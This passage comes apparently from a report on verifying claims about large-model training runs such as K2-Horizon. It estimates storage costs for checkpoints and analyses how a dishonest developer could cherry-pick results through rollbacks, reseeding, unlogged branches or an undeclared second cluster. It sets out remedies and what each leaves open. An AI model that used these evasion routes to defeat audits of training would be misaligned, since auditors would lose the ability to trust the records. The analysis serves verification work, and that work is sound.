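Logging every branch takes little storage if the log contains only records. K2-Horizon saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so 450,000 steps would give about 1,800 records, plus those on abandoned branches. Storing the states takes far more space. At the usual twelve bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of the 379-billion-parameter model takes about 4.5 terabytes, and 1,800 would take 8.2 petabytes. The developers deleted most checkpoints and usually kept one every 5,000 steps, which comes to about 410 terabytes. With exact arithmetic,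 the kept checkpoints are enough to check an abandoned branch, because a verifier can recompute it from the last stored state before it began.

Forbidding new seeds after a restart adds almost no overhead, but it does little if rounding differences still give each attempt a different result. If the arithmetic is also exact, every attempt under the same program ends in the same state, so restarting brings no benefit. However, this combination slows training, and engineers can no longer hope that a plain restart will clear a spike.

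A cap on rollbacks suits stable runs. A cap of five per 100,000 steps would have allowed every K2-Horizon pretraining run except the first phase of the largest model, which had 13.8 per 100,000 steps. A run that exceeds the cap may still be valid, but the verifier should examine its abandoned branches.

The cap must also limit how far back each rollback can go. Suppose again that a run has 810 segments whose effects are independent and add up. A prover allowed to redo ten segments would choose roughly the ten worst and gain about 2.6 segment standard deviations each time. The total gain would be about 0.9 standard deviations of a whole run's result, compared with 44 for the prover who tried ten seeds in every segment. If each rollback could go back to the first step, ten rollbacks would allow eleven complete runs, the best of which would be about 1.6 standard deviations above average.

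| Remedy | Cost to an honest trainer | What a dishonest prover can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Log every branch | small for records, large for stored states | leave branches out of the log |
| Same seeds and exact arithmetic | slower training; plain restarts no longer clear spikes | try different amendments |
| Cap on number and depth of rollbacks | unstable runs may exceed it | use the permitted rollbacks selectively |
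| Fixed rule for rollbacks | engineers lose discretion | choose among results if repeated steps can differ |

None of these remedies exposes a branch that the prover never recorded. Dated records limit secret branches, as they do private schedule extensions, but they have to allow time for real failures. On Lablup's cluster, an average failure took up about 1.7 hours, including lost work, reloading and the usual wait before an automatic retry. If the prover had invented all 23 failures, it would have had about 39 hours for secret branches, or 3% of the training time. ByteDance's dense-model run spent up to 97% of its time on productive training, which leaves a similar margin.

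Dated records can't be used to detect a second cluster that the prover has not declared. With exact arithmetic and fixed seeds, running the unchanged program there would only reproduce the official run. But the prover could also use the cluster to test possible amendments, such as skipping 200 or 500 batches, and then declare the one that worked best as if it were the first idea.
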